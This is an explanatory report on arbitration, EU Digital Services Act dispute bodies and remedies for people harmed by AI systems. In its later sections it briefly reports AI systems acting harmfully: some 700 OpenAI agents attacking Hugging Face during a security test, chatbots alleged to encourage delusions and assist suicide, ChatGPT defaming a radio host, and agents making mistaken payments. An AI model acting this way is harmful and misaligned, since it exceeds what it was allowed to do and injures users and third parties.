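| Repeat employer, arbitrator hears more than one of its cases | 12.0% |

Colvin listed six possible explanations. Four are advantages a large employer would have before any arbitrator: better lawyers, more experience of arbitration, fairer personnel policies, and internal procedures that resolve good claims early. The other two involve the arbitrator, who may hope for more work or may have been picked because the employer knows how he or she tends to rule. Only these two would give an employer an additional advantage when it appears before the same arbitrator again.

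The table therefore mostly supports the first four. Employees won 16.9 per cent of cases against repeat employers, 14.7 points less than against one-time employers. The gap is still 13 points without the cases in which employer and arbitrator met more than once. Employees' win rate in those cases was 6.6 points lower than in other cases against repeat employers. This difference fell to 4.6 points when Colvin counted only second and later meetings, and was then significant only at the 10 per cent level. Colvin and Gough (2015) found both the repeat-employer and the repeat-meeting effects again in 2,802 awards over 11 years.

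Drahozal thought that large firms get better results in arbitration because they settle consumers' strong claims and arbitrate the weak ones. In his AAA sample, consumers won 43.4 per cent of awards against repeat businesses and 56.1 per cent against other businesses. Repeat businesses resolved 71.1 per cent of claims before an award, and other businesses resolved 54.6 per cent.

His figures allow a rough check of whether early settlement explains the gap. Out of 100 claims against occasional businesses, 45.4 reached an award and consumers won 25.5. Out of 100 against repeat businesses, 28.9 reached an award and consumers won 12.5. Assuming both groups faced the same mix of claims, early settlement explains the whole gap only if consumers would have won 13 of the extra 16.5 claims that repeat businesses resolved early, or nearly four-fifths. That is plausible for claims a company chose to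 settle. Early settlement is a weaker explanation for why the same employer does better before an arbitrator it has met more than once.

Securities arbitration is a cleaner test of selection, because both sides receive the same randomly generated list of names and can strike some of them. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied about 9,000 disputes between investors and brokerage firms. They found that arbitrators with industry-friendly records were about 40 per cent more likely to be selected than consumer-friendly ones. Brokerage firms know the arbitrators' records and most investors do not, so a firm can gain an advantage even when both sides have the same formal say.

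### Thousands of claims at once

Companies that choose the arbitration provider usually have to pay its fees too. In 97 per cent of Colvin's cases the employer paid all the fees beyond a small filing charge. Most clauses also ban class actions, so each claimant has to file separately. Claimants' law firms saw that these two terms gave them leverage, because they could sign up thousands of people and file all the claims at once, a tactic called mass arbitration. In 2018 more than 12,000 Uber drivers filed claims with JAMS, another large provider, which charged $1,500 a case. Uber faced a bill of over $18 million before an arbitrator had decided any of the claims.

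Companies responded by trying to avoid the fees. DoorDash, a food delivery company, refused to pay the AAA's fees for claims by more than 5,000 couriers. In February 2020 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered it to arbitrate the claims, at a cost of about $9.5 million. By then DoorDash had rewritten its contracts to send disputes to the CPR Institute, the former UDRP provider. CPR had discussed drafts of a new procedure for mass claims with DoorDash's law firm. Amazon instead dropped its arbitration clause in 2021, after customers had filed some 75,000 claims, and let them sue.

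Arbitration providers have an interest in keeping the companies that name them in their contracts. In 2024 the AAA introduced a flat initial fee of $8,125 for companies facing mass filings, with fees for individual cases due only later. Although claimants' lawyers can now decide how many cases a provider receives, the company still chooses the provider.

Courts have set some limits on businesses' choice of arbitrator. Ticketmaster had moved from JAMS to New Era ADR, a new provider that would decide a few test cases and apply the results to the rest. In October 2024, in *Heckman v. Live Nation*, a federal appeals court refused to enforce the arbitration clause because it found New Era's rules unfair to ticket buyers.

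## What happens when users choose the forum and platforms pay?

Since 2024, social media users in the European Union have been able to take a platform's moderation decision to a private dispute body of their choice, largely at the platform's expense. The largest body, Appeals Centre Europe, found for the user in 88 per cent of its decisions in the year to March 2026, but mostly because platforms had sent it nothing to review. The decisions do not bind platforms, and Meta seems to follow few of them. There is little sign so far that the bodies favour users to attract cases, though such bias would be hard to detect from the published figures.

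### The rules in Article 21

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content. Its Article 21, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reprints, covers decisions to remove or restrict content, suspend accounts or stop payments to a user. It also covers complaints from people who reported a post that the platform left up.

A dispute body needs a certificate from a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The certificate lasts up to five years and can be renewed. The body must show that it is independent of platforms and users, including financially, that it has the relevant expertise, and that its members' pay does not depend on who wins. *Recital 59*, part of the Act's preamble, also calls for conflict-of-interest rules for the people who decide cases. Each body reports to its regulator every year,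 and the regulator must revoke the certificate if the body stops meeting the conditions. A certificate from one country is valid in all 27 EU countries.

The user may pick any body whose certificate covers the dispute, and the platform has no say in the choice. Appeals Centre Europe, the largest body, does not require users to complain to the platform first, according to its *Rules of Procedure*. A body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases. Both sides must engage in good faith, and the platform can refuse to take part only if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved.

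The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays all the body's fees and refunds the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, it can't recover its fees from the user unless the body finds that the user manifestly acted in bad faith. The body's fees may not exceed its costs.

A decision cannot be enforced against either side, and the user can go to court at any stage. A platform that ignores a decision therefore faces only indirect pressure. The Act lists carrying out these decisions as one way the largest platforms can reduce the risks they pose to society, and platforms must publish the share of decisions they carry out.

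### The bodies and their prices

The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* listed nine certified bodies in spring 2026.

| Body | Country | Certified | Main coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADROIT | Malta | July 2024 | Shopping, gaming, finance and content platforms |
| User Rights | Germany | August 2024 | Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, LinkedIn, Pinterest |
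| Online Platform Vitarendező Tanács | Hungary | August 2024 | All disputes, in Hungarian only |
| Appeals Centre Europe | Ireland | September 2024 | Breaches of platform rules on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Threads |
| RTR | Austria | October 2024 | Twelve subjects, including fraud, bullying and privacy, in German |
| ADR Center | Italy | December 2024 | Most kinds of illegal content, in 16 languages |
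| ADR Point | Greece | June 2025 | Illegal speech, fraud, privacy and intellectual property, in 13 languages |
| Central European Appeals Hub | Slovakia | August 2025 | Illegal content and breaches of platform rules |
| Platform Control | Germany | November 2025 | YouTube, Google Maps, Reddit and dating apps, with all very large platforms from May 2026 |

Ireland has since certified a tenth body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (Coimisiún na Meán, *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified*, 2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *Private firm to adjudicate on disputes under DSA* (2026) describes it as a subsidiary of the British press regulator Impress.

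The fees platforms pay vary widely. The Italian body charges them €500 for a routine decision and up to €1,500 for a complex one, according to ADR Center's *Service Fees*. A platform that reverses its decision early pays €250, and one that never responds pays the full price. In Austria, RTR (2026) charges platforms €51.69 for a full reply within 14 days, rising to €465.21 after 45 days, and adds €310.14 if the reply barely addresses the case. Appeals Centre Europe planned to charge platforms €95 a case when it opened, according to ABC News' *Facebook, YouTube and TikTok users in Europe get forum*, plus a €5 user fee that it has since dropped.

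Users have no reason to compare these prices, and the platforms that pay can't choose the body. Under the UDRP the complainant normally both chooses and pays, so a provider can attract cases by being cheap. Under Article 21 only the cap at cost holds prices down, and only if somebody checks the costs. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, asked for uniform standards of expertise, safeguards against abuse and guidance on what counts as a reasonable fee in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024).

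The bodies also differ in how much they depend on fees. User Rights, a Berlin company created for this work, is funded by them. RTR is a public body set up by law, and fees cover only part of its costs. Appeals Centre Europe started with a €15 million grant and is meant to be funded by fees once fully operational. At €95 each, its 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026 would have earned just under €1 million, about a fifteenth of the grant.

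### Winning because the platform sent nothing

According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in the last month as in the first. Its decisions took 65 days on average.

When a dispute arrives, the centre asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user by default. If the platform has left the post up, the centre can instead review it through the user's link.

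| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided by default | Platform overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | More than 5,000 | Nearly all | 35% |
| Content removed | About 2,000 | About two-thirds | 52% |
| Content left up | Nearly 5,000 | About a third | 63% |
| All decisions | 12,400 | 72% | 59% |

The centre reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714. The other 7,378 decisions were defaults. RTÉ reported that about half of the centre's decisions in its first ten months were defaults. The share of defaults rose after the centre began to accept disputes over suspended accounts in June 2025. Meta was the main cause, since it sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts.

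Platforms sometimes tell the centre that they cannot find the content, or that repeated sharing of doubtful posts falls outside Article 21. In 2025 YouTube objected that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive user data, as The Sun (Malaysia) reported. YouTube and the centre later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first content.

A default therefore does not show whether the platform's decision was right. If the platforms had been right in every default case, they would have erred in 17 per cent of all the centre's decisions, and if they had been wrong in every one, in 88 per cent. The 59 per cent error rate in reviewed cases does not settle the true rate, because platforms mostly control which cases the centre can review. A platform that sent only the cases it expected to win would appear to make fewer errors than it does.

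User Rights has the same problem. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that it received 8,749 cases in 2025 and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded proceedings. In cases about restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, it decided 66 per cent because information was missing, nearly always for the user. Platforms lost 72.1 per cent of the cases in which it carried out a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software to platforms, so both employers gain if platforms take these disputes seriously.

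Article 21 has no rule on defaults, so the bodies chose this one. The UDRP formally requires a complainant to prove its case even when the other side is silent. The bodies' rule is easier to defend because the platform usually holds the missing evidence, whereas a trademark owner already has most of what it needs. The bodies' rule also gives platforms a reason to answer, though a weak one when they are free to ignore the result.

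The system remains small. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal procedures in two years, and that platforms reversed about 30 per cent. The Appeals Centre's 24,000 disputes in a year equal about one for every 3,400 internal complaints in an average year. The centre blames platforms for not telling users that dispute bodies exist. In July 2025 a network of these bodies asked TikTok to improve its notices. TikTok expected to make changes by the end of the year but did not answer a follow-up letter in December. Although platforms cannot choose the forum, they can affect how many users find one.

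### What happens after a decision

A Czech photographer complained to the Appeals Centre in December 2025 after Facebook removed a nude photograph with the nipples blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre overturned the removal, and Meta restored the picture for adult users in March 2026. That month, the centre also ruled that TikTok should have taken down a news clip about the war in Ukraine that somebody had altered with an artificial voice and matching lip movements, but the clip was still online in mid-April.

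Platforms do not consistently tell the centre what they did, so it is unclear which of these results is typical. The centre made more than 1,000 decisions for three civil society groups that report hate speech, and ruled against the platform in 68 per cent of the disputes it reviewed. It knows of only a handful of these decisions that platforms carried out.

User Rights tracks compliance more closely and reports two measures. The first is the share of cases in which the platform ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended, which was 64.9 per cent overall, close to 90 per cent at TikTok and about 13 per cent at Meta. It includes cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so a body could improve its score by agreeing more often. The second is the share of complainants who got what they wanted, because the platform either reversed its own decision early or carried out the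 User Rights decision. This share was 69 per cent at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and below 7 per cent at Meta.

The same dispute body handled all the cases, so its own conduct cannot explain such a wide gap between platforms. RTR had a similar experience. Its *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) reports good cooperation with Google, TikTok and the owner of Tinder and Hinge, but still no way to work with Meta on individual cases, although Facebook and Instagram accounted for about 44 per cent of RTR's caseload.

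In *Rights without reach* (2025), HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face online abuse, reports on 50 cases it brought to four bodies between October 2024 and July 2025. By mid-August, ADROIT had decided none of its 11 cases and RTR had decided one of its 14. User Rights upheld HateAid's complaint in every case it closed. When a body found content illegal, the platform had removed it in about 65 per cent of cases, though HateAid could not always tell whether the decision was the reason.

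RTR's reported average of 43 days per case covers only cases in which it could reach the platform, so it does not necessarily contradict HateAid's experience. User Rights' perfect record does not suggest leniency, because HateAid's lawyers had selected only content they thought highly likely to be illegal.

### Do the bodies have to please users?

A body funded by fees earns more when more users bring it disputes. It gains nothing from pleasing platforms, which cannot choose it or take their disputes elsewhere. This puts platforms in the same position as domain name holders under the UDRP, and the same logic implies that bodies will compete for complainants by ruling for them. ADR Center's price list creates related incentives, because the body earns nothing from a case it rejects and twice as much from a decision as from an early settlement.

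A dispute body still benefits from a larger caseload, even though certification and the non-binding nature of its decisions are usually said to limit the danger. Members' pay cannot depend on the result, fees cannot exceed costs, and a regulator can withdraw the certificate. But a body that makes no profit still needs cases to pay its staff, and a regulator can't easily detect a bias towards users from annual totals.

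The lack of binding force is a stronger safeguard for platforms, because a wrong decision costs them at most a fee. It also limits what a body can offer users. Someone who wants an account back gains little from a favourable ruling that the platform ignores, and the Appeals Centre hears from frustrated users in this position every week. To be useful, a body needs platforms to send evidence and carry out its decisions. This gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, which counteracts its incentive to please users.

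Most users probably could not shop for a lenient body. A person with one suspended account has no record of past decisions to consult and, according to RTR, finds a body through a platform's notice, a search or a referral. Organisations that file many complaints are better placed to do so. HateAid sent only two cases to the Appeals Centre because the centre applies platform rules and does not consider whether content is illegal. Choosing a body by its scope harms nobody, but HateAid now also knows which body upheld all its complaints.

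Such repeat players matter to the centre. The three hate speech groups alone brought more than a third of the disputes in which it reviewed content, and it attributes its record month in March 2026 to user groups. It has since arranged to receive disputes from motorsport clubs through a campaign against online abuse. Recruiting complainants this way resembles arbitration firms' marketing to banks, though the complainants here are often victims of abuse.

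Several figures count against the theory that bodies rule for users to win their business:

- The Appeals Centre ruled for the platform in 41 per cent of the cases it reviewed, including 69 per cent of complaints about misinformation left online and all 19 about restricted goods.
- The centre and User Rights each turned away almost half of the cases they received, although a body short of fees would want to accept as many as possible. RTR, which depends least on fees, accepted 92 per cent.
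- The centre received far more cases than User Rights despite overturning platforms less often on review.

This evidence is inconclusive because the bodies cover different platforms, languages and subjects, and their reporting periods differ. Differences in their caseloads may therefore have nothing to do with their rulings. A high rate of overturned decisions is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Platforms reverse many of their own decisions when users complain internally. Kieran Maynard analysed their reports for the second half of 2025 and found a rate of 39.1 per cent where they disclosed results, but the disputes that go to an outside body may be stronger or weaker than those. Nobody has published a comparison of how two bodies decided the same disputes, which would show whether one is more generous to users.

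### Meta's money and the Appeals Centre

Critics have so far worried more about influence from the platforms. In *Vying for the Scales*, law professors Gradoni and Ortolani (2025) argued that platforms have an interest in helping to create dispute bodies that keep costs low. Their example is the Appeals Centre, which received its start-up grant from the Oversight Board Trust. Meta set up and funded the trust to run the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation. Three of the trust's trustees were the centre's founding directors, and they appointed Hughes, previously the Oversight Board's director, as the centre's chief executive.

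The Irish regulator accepted that the centre could be independent if its board changed. Coimisiún na Meán (2025) said that Meta had given up control of the trust's assets and that the grant was irrevocable and non-renewable. The Oversight Board also announced that the trust would give no more money. According to internal documents that Gradoni and Ortolani obtained through a freedom of information request, the regulator noted that the founding directors would not decide cases. As a condition of certification, it also required the centre to appoint four more directors without links to Meta or other platforms, giving them a majority of four to three.

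Gradoni and Ortolani thought this insufficient. A general meeting of the board needs 66 per cent of its members, rounded up, which is five out of seven, so the four unconnected directors cannot hold one without at least one of the founding three. They also objected that first-level reviewers apply only the platform's own content policies, and that fundamental rights are considered only if a case goes to a more senior reviewer.

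The centre's decisions show no favour to Meta. In disputes over content left up, it ruled against Facebook and Instagram in 876 of 1,369 reviewed cases (64 per cent) and against TikTok and YouTube in 474 of 791 (60 per cent). In disputes over removed content, it ruled against the two Meta platforms in 52 per cent of cases and against TikTok in 49 per cent. The cases may differ between platforms, but these rates would be unlikely if the centre were protecting its funder. The grant may have helped Meta less visibly, by keeping the price per case low for every platform.

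### Regulators and courts

No court appears to have ruled on the bodies' fees or impartiality. All six bodies that held certificates in March 2025 were still on the Commission's list a year later, so no regulator had withdrawn their certificates. The Irish regulator's condition on the Appeals Centre's board is the clearest example of a regulator acting on concerns about independence, and it was imposed before the centre had decided any cases.

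The Commission has ordered a study of the system, covering the admissibility of complaints, how platforms share data, the dispute bodies' cost structures and whether outcomes can take effect across borders (Tar, 2026, *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement*). Separately, platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the Commission are discussing common standards during 2026, including what a platform must send when someone challenges an account suspension.

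## What can a person harmed by an AI system do today?

A person harmed by an AI system in late 2026 can sue, ask a platform to take something down, or complain to a regulator. Few places offer a cheap and neutral decision on compensation. The European Union's new product liability rules help people who suffer physical or psychological injury, but they do not cover purely financial losses, and people can use them only by going to court. In the United States, OpenAI's terms send most ChatGPT users' disputes to an arbitration provider that the company chose, while Anthropic's terms let users of its chatbot, Claude, sue.

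### What each kind of claim needs

| Harm | Who is responsible | What the person must prove | Who holds the evidence | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual or defamatory deepfake | Whoever made or posted it, and sometimes the toolmaker or platform | Lack of consent, or a damaging falsehood | The victim has the image; the platform may know who posted it | Fast removal |
| Wrong automated decision on a job, credit or benefits | The employer, lender or agency, and sometimes its software supplier | An error or unlawful discrimination | The decision-maker and its supplier | Reasons and a fresh decision |
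| Bad advice or psychological injury from a chatbot | The developer | A defect or carelessness that caused the injury | The user has the conversation; the developer has its test results | Compensation |
| Financial loss caused by an agent | Disputed between the user, the developer and the bank | What the user authorised and what the agent did | The developer and the bank | A refund |
| Use of copyrighted work in training | The developer | Ownership, and copying that the law does not excuse | The developer | Payment |

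A domain name panel can decide a case on paper because it has few questions to answer and a simple order to make. Sexual deepfake cases are the most similar. The victim has to show only who appears in the image and that they did not consent, and whoever posted it may never reply. A death after months of conversation with a chatbot is much harder to judge, because a court has to decide why the person died and whether a safer product would have prevented it. An AI agent's mistake may involve a small sum and a clear log, but the law has not settled who should pay.

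### Taking down a deepfake

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request must identify the image and state that the person did not consent to its publication.

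The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The Act does not let victims sue a platform that ignores them, and it provides no compensation. The platform, not a neutral decision-maker, judges each request, and the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The person who posted the image has no right to reply, so a platform's safest choice is to remove whatever people report.

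The Act covers only intimate images, so it would not cover a faked recording of a head teacher making racist remarks. The teacher would have to rely on the platform's own rules or sue for defamation. In the European Union, if the platform refused to remove the recording, the teacher could also go to one of the dispute bodies under Article 21, though its decision would not bind the platform.

Defamation claims against AI developers are hard to win. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the answer, and Walters conceded he had suffered no actual loss.

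### Challenging an automated decision

Rejected job applicants usually learn only that they were rejected. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from the American company Workday, and was turned down every time. He sued Workday for discrimination. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Mobley still had to prove the discrimination, and most people who are refused a single job or loan could not bring a lawsuit on this scale.

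European law gives people more help in finding out what happened. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, a person can ask for human review of many serious decisions that a computer made alone. An Austrian customer was refused a cheap phone contract after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data.

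The EU's AI Act adds two rights. Under Article 85, anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority uses complaints to guide its inspections and does not have to decide the person's dispute or award money. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision with serious effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

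The right to an explanation applies to a list of high-risk uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The EU has postponed the main duties for those uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Until then, organisations do not have to keep all the records needed for a good explanation. An explanation does not reverse the decision, but it helps the person work out whether to challenge it under some other law.

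### Suing over what a chatbot said

People who blame a chatbot for an injury or a death mostly go to court. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, had brought a dozen with other lawyers and filed four more on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the California courts have joined many of these cases in one coordinated proceeding. Families in that proceeding don't each have to argue the same preliminary points, but each still has to prove what caused its own loss.

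State governments have also started to sue. Florida did so in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also object to how OpenAI collected children's data. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policy for the whole industry.

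California sued OpenAI on 16 November over an incident in July, when about 700 of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI said it was working to address such behaviour by its models and that the suit targeted a problem faced by "every major AI lab".

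A state can sue without finding an injured person willing to spend years in court, and it doesn't need each user's consent. But its main aim is to change the company's conduct. California is seeking court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, and $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to the state's investigators. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting every person the company misled would produce a far larger figure. Either way, the penalties would not compensate a particular family for an injury.

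The California case also shows how hard it is to get evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested that allegation yet. If it is true, a person with one claim and no power to issue subpoenas before suing has little chance of learning what the developer knew.

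### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU has tried to reduce this problem for some injuries. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes software a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The directive applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026. A model released earlier stays under the old rules, although a court may treat it as a new product if a later update changes it enough.

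The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Several rules make this easier:

1. If the person shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the person has shown this to be likely.
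4. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The second rule resembles Appeals Centre Europe's practice of deciding for the user when a platform sends nothing, except that a court's judgment binds the company. But the disclosure rule applies only in national courts, so a cheaper tribunal would need a similar power of its own.

A developer, a firm that sells the system under its own brand, and an importer can all be liable. They cannot limit their liability to the injured person by contract, so the caps in AI companies' terms have no effect on these claims. The person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside a commercial activity.

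The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the person did not use for work. It does not cover the loss of a job to a biased screening tool or of a reputation to a deepfake. A claim over bad medical advice may also fail, because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled against a newspaper reader who had injured herself by following a printed health tip, holding that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper defective. A chatbot developer could argue that its chatbot's answers are information too. A claimant could reply that a chatbot is software, which produces the answer for one user and can be designed to refuse dangerous requests. The courts have not yet settled this.

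Countries also have to put the directive into effect through national law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian developer's guide to the change, reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Until a national law was in force, an Austrian could not normally rely on the directive itself against a private company.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, for harms outside product liability. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and presume a causal link in some fault-based claims, which could have helped a rejected job applicant. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

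In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about whether to revive a proposed AI liability law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members wanted a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough. The AI Act sets duties for companies but does not entitle victims to damages, so it does not replace a liability law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview with the Socialist member Brando Benifei, includes among the difficulties how to divide responsibility among the several companies that build and sell an AI system.

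### When an agent loses the money

An AI agent can buy things, move money and sign in to accounts for its user. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, said it was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, according to *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026). *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) reports that the bank also warned customers they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. The new European directive does not help a customer whose agent makes a mistaken payment, because the loss is purely financial.

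American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* calls it an open question who absorbs the loss when an agent makes a mistake. The user can blame the developer, the developer can point to the user's instructions, and the bank can point out that the login was valid. For now, the contracts mostly favour the companies.

### What users have already agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading chatbot companies, send their American users' disputes to different places. The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). OpenAI has separate terms for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

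| Subject | OpenAI, in force from January 2026 | Anthropic, in force from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where disputes go | Arbitration, or small claims court for individual claims | State or federal courts in San Francisco |
| Choice of provider | National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM) | None needed |
| Class actions | Banned | Not banned |
| Before filing | Up to 60 days of informal talks | No such step |
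| Limit on what the company owes | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |

OpenAI's users agree to "final and binding arbitration" and to bring claims "on an individual basis only". They can opt out by filling in a form within 30 days of opening an account, but new users have little reason to look for the form because they have no dispute yet. A user with a complaint must first describe it on another form, *Informal Dispute Resolutions*, and either side can then ask for a settlement conference.

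NAM, which is unrelated to the National Arbitration Forum (NAF), then administers the case. A single arbitrator, who must be a retired judge or a California lawyer, hears it by video if possible. OpenAI will not seek its legal costs unless the claim is frivolous. These features could make the process more convenient than a lawsuit. But OpenAI chose NAM before any dispute arose, as the banks did with NAF.

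The company has also prepared for mass arbitration. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, NAM groups them into batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees for each batch. The 12,000 drivers who filed claims against Uber would have formed 240 batches. At the $1,500 a case that JAMS charged, Uber's bill would have fallen from $18 million to $360,000, though NAM may charge more for a batch. Batching removes most of the pressure that fees put on a company to settle.

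The ban on class actions matters most when many people each lose a little. In May 2026 a user filed a proposed class action that accused OpenAI of letting third parties collect what people typed into ChatGPT. The law firm blog FKKS's *Are your terms of use enforceable?* notes that the arbitration clause is an obstacle to the case. Anthropic's customers do not face this obstacle. Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* reports that subscribers to its Claude Max plans brought a proposed class action over the promise of five or 20 times more usage. A judge has let key claims proceed and dismissed others, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026).

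Anthropic's terms are harsher in other ways. A user in Florida has to sue in San Francisco. Users are responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything Claude does on their behalf, and must cover Anthropic's losses from claims arising from their use. OpenAI requires this kind of indemnity only from businesses. If a court enforced both companies' liability caps in full, someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, so a claim over an agent's $5,000 mistake would be pointless. Both companies accept that some laws override the caps.

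Other chatbot companies have also chosen how disputes with users are resolved. Google's 2024 terms sent them to the courts of Santa Clara County, California. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, chose arbitration. A Texas mother told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had tried to hold her to terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15, including a $100 cap on liability.

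The clauses in a company's terms generally bind only people who accepted them. Someone who appears in a deepfake made with a tool they never used has not accepted them, and neither has a rejected job applicant who had no contract with the software supplier. These people can go to court, but the company's terms cannot give them a cheaper procedure. The UDRP solved a similar problem by binding every domain holder in advance and letting outsiders bring complaints. AI developers could likewise bind themselves to answer complaints from people who are not their customers.

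### One claims process that paid

Authors obtained the largest sum so far through a class action against Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of pirated books. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that copyright law allowed Anthropic to train its models on books as fair use, but not to keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval that September.

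The settlement covered about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees and costs. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Authors and publishers could search a public list for their titles and file a claim online. They did not have to show that the copying had reduced their sales, because American law sets minimum damages for registered works.

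The process could be this simple because Anthropic had done the same thing to every author, and the pirate libraries' catalogues showed which books it had taken. Chatbot injuries differ from case to case, and no such catalogue records them. The settlement also depended on a class action, which OpenAI's terms forbid for disputes with its users. Authors could bring one because they sued as copyright owners, and their claims did not arise from using a chatbot.

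An individual author has a cheaper option in the US Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims body that opened in 2022. Filing a case costs $100, and the board can award up to $30,000. But the respondent can opt out, and an AI developer that expects many similar claims has good reason to do so.

### Proposals for cheaper redress

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested in 2023 that the UK government consider an AI ombudsman. An ombudsman is an independent office that investigates complaints without a court hearing. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is a possible model. Customers complain for free, financial firms fund the service through a levy and case fees, and a decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. An AI ombudsman could demand a developer's logs and interpret them for the user. It would need technical staff and a law requiring developers to take part.

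A no-fault fund would pay victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Tracy Pearl, an American law professor, proposed one for people hurt in crashes of self-driving vehicles. She modelled it on the US vaccine injury programme, which is funded by a small tax on each dose. A fund works well for crashes because a collision is easy to identify. A fund for psychological injury would be harder to run because it would still have to decide whether the chatbot or something else caused the harm. The EU's product liability directive already lets governments set up compensation schemes for victims when no liable company can be found or the liable company is insolvent, but it recommends against using public revenue to pay for them.

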